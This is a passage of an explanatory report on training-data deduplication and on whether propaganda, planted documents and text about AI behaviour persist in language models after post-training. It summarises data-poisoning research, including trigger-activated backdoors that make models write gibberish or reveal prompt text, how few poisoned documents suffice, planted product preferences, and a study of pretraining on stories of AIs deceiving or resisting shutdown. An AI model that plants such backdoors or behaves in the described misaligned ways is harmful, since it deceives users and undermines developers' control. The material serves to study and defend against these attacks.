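Apertus relied on the existing deduplication of the collections it used. FineWeb was deduplicated only within snapshots, and the Apertus team drew overlapping selections from it at different stages of training, so some pages were repeated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) follows Olmo 3 in repeating pages according to quality instead of cluster size. A classifier sorts pages into 20 quality tiers, and the developers set how often to repeat each tier. In their tests, keeping only the top three tiers worked best at the smallest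 scale and the top six at the largest.

The main methods of deduplication differ in what they remove:

| Method | What it removes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact document matching | Documents that are identical | A copy with one changed character |
| Near-duplicate matching, usually with MinHash | Documents that share most of their shingles | A passage that appears in otherwise different documents |
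| Substring matching with a suffix array | Repeated passages above a set length | A passage with a word changed every few dozen tokens |
| Semantic matching with embeddings | Documents with very similar meanings, including some translations | A shared passage in documents about different subjects |

A deduplication method's settings also affect which pages count as duplicates. K2-V2 used 13-word shingles, while FineWeb used five-word ones. For the 450-word page with ten scattered changes, the similarity is 0.80 with five-word shingles but 0.54 with 13-word ones, so the two versions are more likely to count as different pages under K2-V2's settings.

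Developers often combine deduplication methods. The Falcon and Olmo 3 teams, for example, removed both near-duplicate documents and repeated passages. The FineWeb and K2-V2 teams compared only whole documents, which leaves widely quoted passages in place.

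## Propaganda and planted documents: does repetition make a behaviour last?

A model can learn more than wording from repeated text. If thousands of pages contain the same claim, a model may come to favour that claim even if it can't recite any of the pages. It may also learn a behaviour, such as praising a government or writing nonsense after a certain phrase.

Before releasing a chatbot, developers put the model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A behaviour is entrenched if the model learns it in pretraining and still shows it after post-training.

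### Testing whether a behaviour lasts

To test for entrenchment, researchers train two models that differ only in the text under study. They give both the same post-training and compare them before and after. The share of the effect that survives is

retention = difference after post-training / difference before post-training

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, ran this test on planted opinions. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and added short texts to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new sentences that favoured the same company.

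When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, this preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After post-training, 7.4 points (40%) of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 points (14%) in the largest. The opinions mostly faded even though the post-training examples were general chat and safety conversations that weren't meant to correct them.

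### Scripted news in Chinese training data

Governments repeat claims on a much larger scale. China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, writes scripts that newspapers publish as articles, so similar text appears in many outlets. Waight, Yang and colleagues' *State media control influences large language models* (2026) looked for this text in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl. The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, then added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

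The researchers compared these articles with almost 190 million Chinese-language pages, using runs of five words. Their measure was cosine similarity, which for two texts without internal repetition equals

shared runs / √(runs in the first text × runs in the second)

A page counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against any of the articles. The 3.1 million matching pages made up 1.64% of all the pages, and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites.

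CulturaX's makers had already removed duplicates, but a similarity of 0.2 is far below the usual threshold for a near-duplicate. Two pages with 500 runs each that share 100 of them score 0.2, and their Jaccard similarity is only 100/900, or 0.11. FineWeb's MinHash settings would match about one such pair in three million. The low threshold finds paragraphs shared by otherwise different pages. It could also match pages that share only stock political phrases, although human annotators generally suspected copying when they examined matched pairs.

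Waight and colleagues then tested whether commercial models had memorized this language. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state articles from other pages, and about 1,000 that were typical of the other pages. They prompted each model with the first ten words of a phrase and counted it as memorized if the output differed from the true ending by no more than about 40%. Five GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases.

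This test is much easier than reproducing 50 tokens exactly, and a model can sometimes guess a ten-word ending. Guessing probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. But they chose phrases that models were likely to memorize, so the rates don't show how much state media a model has stored. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates.

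### From memorized phrases to favourable answers

A model can memorize a slogan without its answers reflecting the opinion behind it. To test whether state news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents from one of three sources: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China.

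After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. The other two sources also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

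The change survived post-training, but this was not a demanding test of whether it would last. The state news came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have a stronger effect, and the post-training was not designed to correct political bias. The experiment also varied the number of articles rather than the number of copies of each. Scripted news may have had the largest effect because its wording is more uniform, or because it praises the government more.

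If commercial models have learned from state news in the same way, their answers should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and had nine research assistants compare them. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

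The researchers also compared models' answers about the governments of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers were in the local language compared with English. Messing reports that the pattern holds for current models, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

These differences could also have causes other than state news. Censorship removes criticism from the web, and people who write in Chinese may view their government more favourably than people who write about it in English. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their results has other explanations, and they base their case on all the results together. The evidence is strong that state news is in training data and can change a model's answers. There is weaker evidence for how much of the gap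 in commercial models comes from state news, because outsiders can't retrain those models without it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, the sites publish no original content. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed at 49 countries, according to an excerpt from NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the network's real audience might be chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

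Two audits in spring 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether the tactic works. In March, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of their answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22% (infoDOCKET, 2025).

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots on 13 prompts in April. They ran each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

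Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They also object that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation, which would make the 33.55% too high. But their audit was small, and three of its 13 prompts concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users receive false claims, because both teams were deliberately looking for them.

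### Training data or live search?

Chatbots can pick up a claim from their training data or from a live web search. All 34 answers that cited the Pravda network responded to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find little besides the false story.

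This is a good explanation for the citations, but not for all the false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, while another 17 supported one without such a link. The models might have learned those claims in training, found them on other websites or accepted what the prompt implied. An audit would need to run the same prompts with search turned off to separate these possibilities.

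Live search can change a model's answers without further training. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models state media articles to use when answering questions about territorial disputes in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from. A network of mirrored sites could therefore influence a chatbot through search even if developers removed all its pages from the training data. Nobody has measured how much the Pravda network has influenced models through training.

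### How many planted documents are enough?

Researchers can study the effect of planted documents directly by adding their own to a model's training data, a technique called data poisoning. Many of these experiments create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the backdoor made a model write gibberish.

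Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. Planting 250 documents created a backdoor at every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

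The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they resumed training a Pythia model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. These results show how few documents can create a behaviour, but not that the behaviour lasts.

An earlier experiment did include post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They then post-trained the models in two stages to make them helpful and safe.

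| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Revealing the text of a prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

The gibberish backdoor also persisted when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. Souly and colleagues planted a similar amount, 250 documents totalling about 420,000 tokens, but they tested their models before post-training.

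Only the behaviour that safety training directly opposes disappeared. The opinions in Graf and colleagues' models mostly faded without being targeted, which conflicts with the idea that planted behaviours last unless post-training targets them. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain the conflict, but neither tested this.

### Pretraining on text about AI

Backdoors are deliberate attacks, but ordinary web text might also teach a model to behave badly. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model trained on them could learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

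The researchers had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 write questions based on writings on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI two choices, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. For each of 2,671 questions, AI models generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaved badly and about 2,800 in which it behaved well. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, so the same scenario recurred in thousands of different wordings. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text for the models that received them. The researchers generated no documents for another 1,503 questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

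| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, limited to the situations they described, while those about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to other questions.

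The good behaviour also lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the misaligned examples was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

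Timing also mattered. When the team added documents about misaligned AI only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment did survive post-training. Adding 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI in the last 1% of pretraining reduced misalignment after post-training to 15.2%, while adding about 11 times as much text throughout pretraining reduced it to 13.2%. Repetition late in pretraining can therefore have almost as much effect as far more text spread over the whole run.

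These results come from multiple-choice questions and a single training run for each kind of data. They show which option a model picks, which may differ from how it would act on a task. Post-training also generally encourages good behaviour, so if good behaviour persists, that is weaker evidence of entrenchment than if bad behaviour did.

### A constant count despite dilution

The Hubble models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues, however, found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor a model whether the corpus was small or large. These findings seem to conflict, since a larger corpus that dilutes a repeated passage should also dilute a planted document.

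A simple theory also predicts dilution. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the average training loss as

L = (1 − ε) × L_clean + ε × L_planted

where ε is the planted share of the data. If training fully minimised this loss, only the share would matter, and 250 documents would have less effect in a larger corpus. In their own experiments, the increase in perplexity on clean text followed a power law in ε. But each comparison used a fixed amount of training text, so the number of planted tokens rose in step with the share. The experiments therefore can't show which of the two matters.

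Model size explains part of the conflict. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on larger corpora, and larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text. But they also varied the amount of text fourfold at a fixed model size, by training models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and double the usual amount. The backdoor still worked about equally well across this range, which is close to the fivefold range in Hubble.

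A planted behaviour may survive in a larger corpus if its trigger is rare in ordinary text. Suppose a model learns to continue a phrase in proportion to how often each continuation follows it in the training data. If 250 planted documents continue the phrase one way and 1,000 ordinary documents continue it in other ways, the planted continuation has a 20% share. In a corpus 20 times larger, with 20,000 such ordinary documents, its share falls to 1.2%. If the phrase appears only in the planted documents, the share is 100% in either corpus. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments varied how common the trigger was in ordinary text. It also can't be the whole explanation, since the Hubble team removed other copies of its passages from the web text and still found dilution.

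The opinions that Graf and colleagues planted had no trigger, so they offer a partial check. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can work out how many planted tokens each one processed. Each row of this table compares two models that trained on similar numbers of planted tokens, which made up one-tenth as large a share of the larger model's training data. The figures show how far the preference shifted before post-training.

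| Planted tokens (approximate) | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 280,000 | 9.5 points (65 million parameters) | 11.1 points (709 million) |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 16.0 points (150 million) | 11.2 points (1.3 billion) |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 18.6 points (65 million) | 17.6 points (709 million) |
| 5.2 to 6 million | 20.1 points (150 million) | 18.7 points (1.3 billion) |

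In three of the four rows, the shifts are within two points of each other despite the tenfold difference in share. The last two rows are less informative because the effect levels off at about 20 points. Still, the number of planted tokens seems to predict the effect better than their share does, even without a trigger. Larger models may also learn more from each document, which would hide some of the effect of dilution.

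The backdoor test counts any gibberish as success, whereas reproducing a passage requires the exact words. Once a model is writing pure gibberish, its score can hardly rise further, so the test may not detect moderate dilution. Membership inference scores in the Hubble tests had similarly little room to rise, as they were already close to 1 at 256 copies. If 250 documents are enough to bring both measures close to their maximum, the two results may conflict less than they seem to. This is probably the best available explanation, but testing it would require measuring a backdoor and a repeated passage in the same models.

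Models partly forget a text between exposures, so the gap between planted documents could matter. In Souly and colleagues' largest run, the model processed a planted document about once every billion tokens. In Hubble's larger corpus, a text with 16 copies appeared once every 31 billion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 planted documents would appear once every 60 billion, nearly 60 times less often than in the largest backdoor experiment. It is not known whether 250 would still be enough to create a backdoor.

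More clean text doesn't always weaken a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on clean examples mixed with poisoned ones designed to teach a persona. Qwen3-8B showed the persona 39% to 61% of the time when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, but at most 4.9% of the time when 60% or more were. The effect depended on the clean examples being the same kind as the poisoned ones. When the clean data was general instructions, the model almost never showed the persona. These results come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so they don't explain the constant count.

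### Would deduplication have removed the text?

Most deduplication software compares wording, while a claim or habit can recur in many wordings. Its likely effect therefore differs between these cases.

| Text | How the versions differ | Likely effect of deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted Chinese news | Reprints, edited articles and shared paragraphs on different pages | Removes close copies but leaves many partial ones |
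| Pravda network | Reprints on many sites in dozens of languages | Removes close reprints but not translations |
| Backdoor documents | Different text in each, apart from the trigger | Removes almost nothing |
| Planted opinions | The same short texts, sometimes inside unrelated pages | Depends on whether it compares passages or whole pages |
| Documents about AI behaviour | Thousands of different accounts of one scenario | Removes little unless it compares meaning |

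Li and colleagues found 118 million articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2 from the websites of state media in 136 countries, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Deduplicating across the whole collection would remove about half of them but still leave 58 million. State media also account for a large part of the available text in some languages, including 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2.

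Li and colleagues identified articles by web address, so they didn't count reprints on other sites. They found that state media made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages, while Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% by wording in CulturaX. The corpora differ, but the gap fits the finding that most pages matching scripted news were not on known government or news sites. Blocking official domains would leave most of those pages in place.

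Whether deduplication removes planted opinions depends on what it compares. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so their models must have trained on each text many times. Removing exact copies would have left only those 40. But when they simulated planting such texts inside ordinary web pages, a deduplication filter that compared whole documents had no effect on how many survived. A search for repeated passages might catch them, although the texts averaged only 37.5 words, which is close to the 50-token minimum such searches usually use.

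Some developers also use AI to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the less natural kinds of planted text, such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions kept their meaning. Rewriting could make such opinions harder to find, because identical copies would end up worded differently.

Semantic deduplication could in principle find claims repeated in different wordings, including the thousands of stories about the same AI scenario. But accurate claims are repeated this way too. Ten newspapers that independently confirm an event will publish ten similar articles, and software that compares only meaning can't distinguish these from ten versions of a government script.
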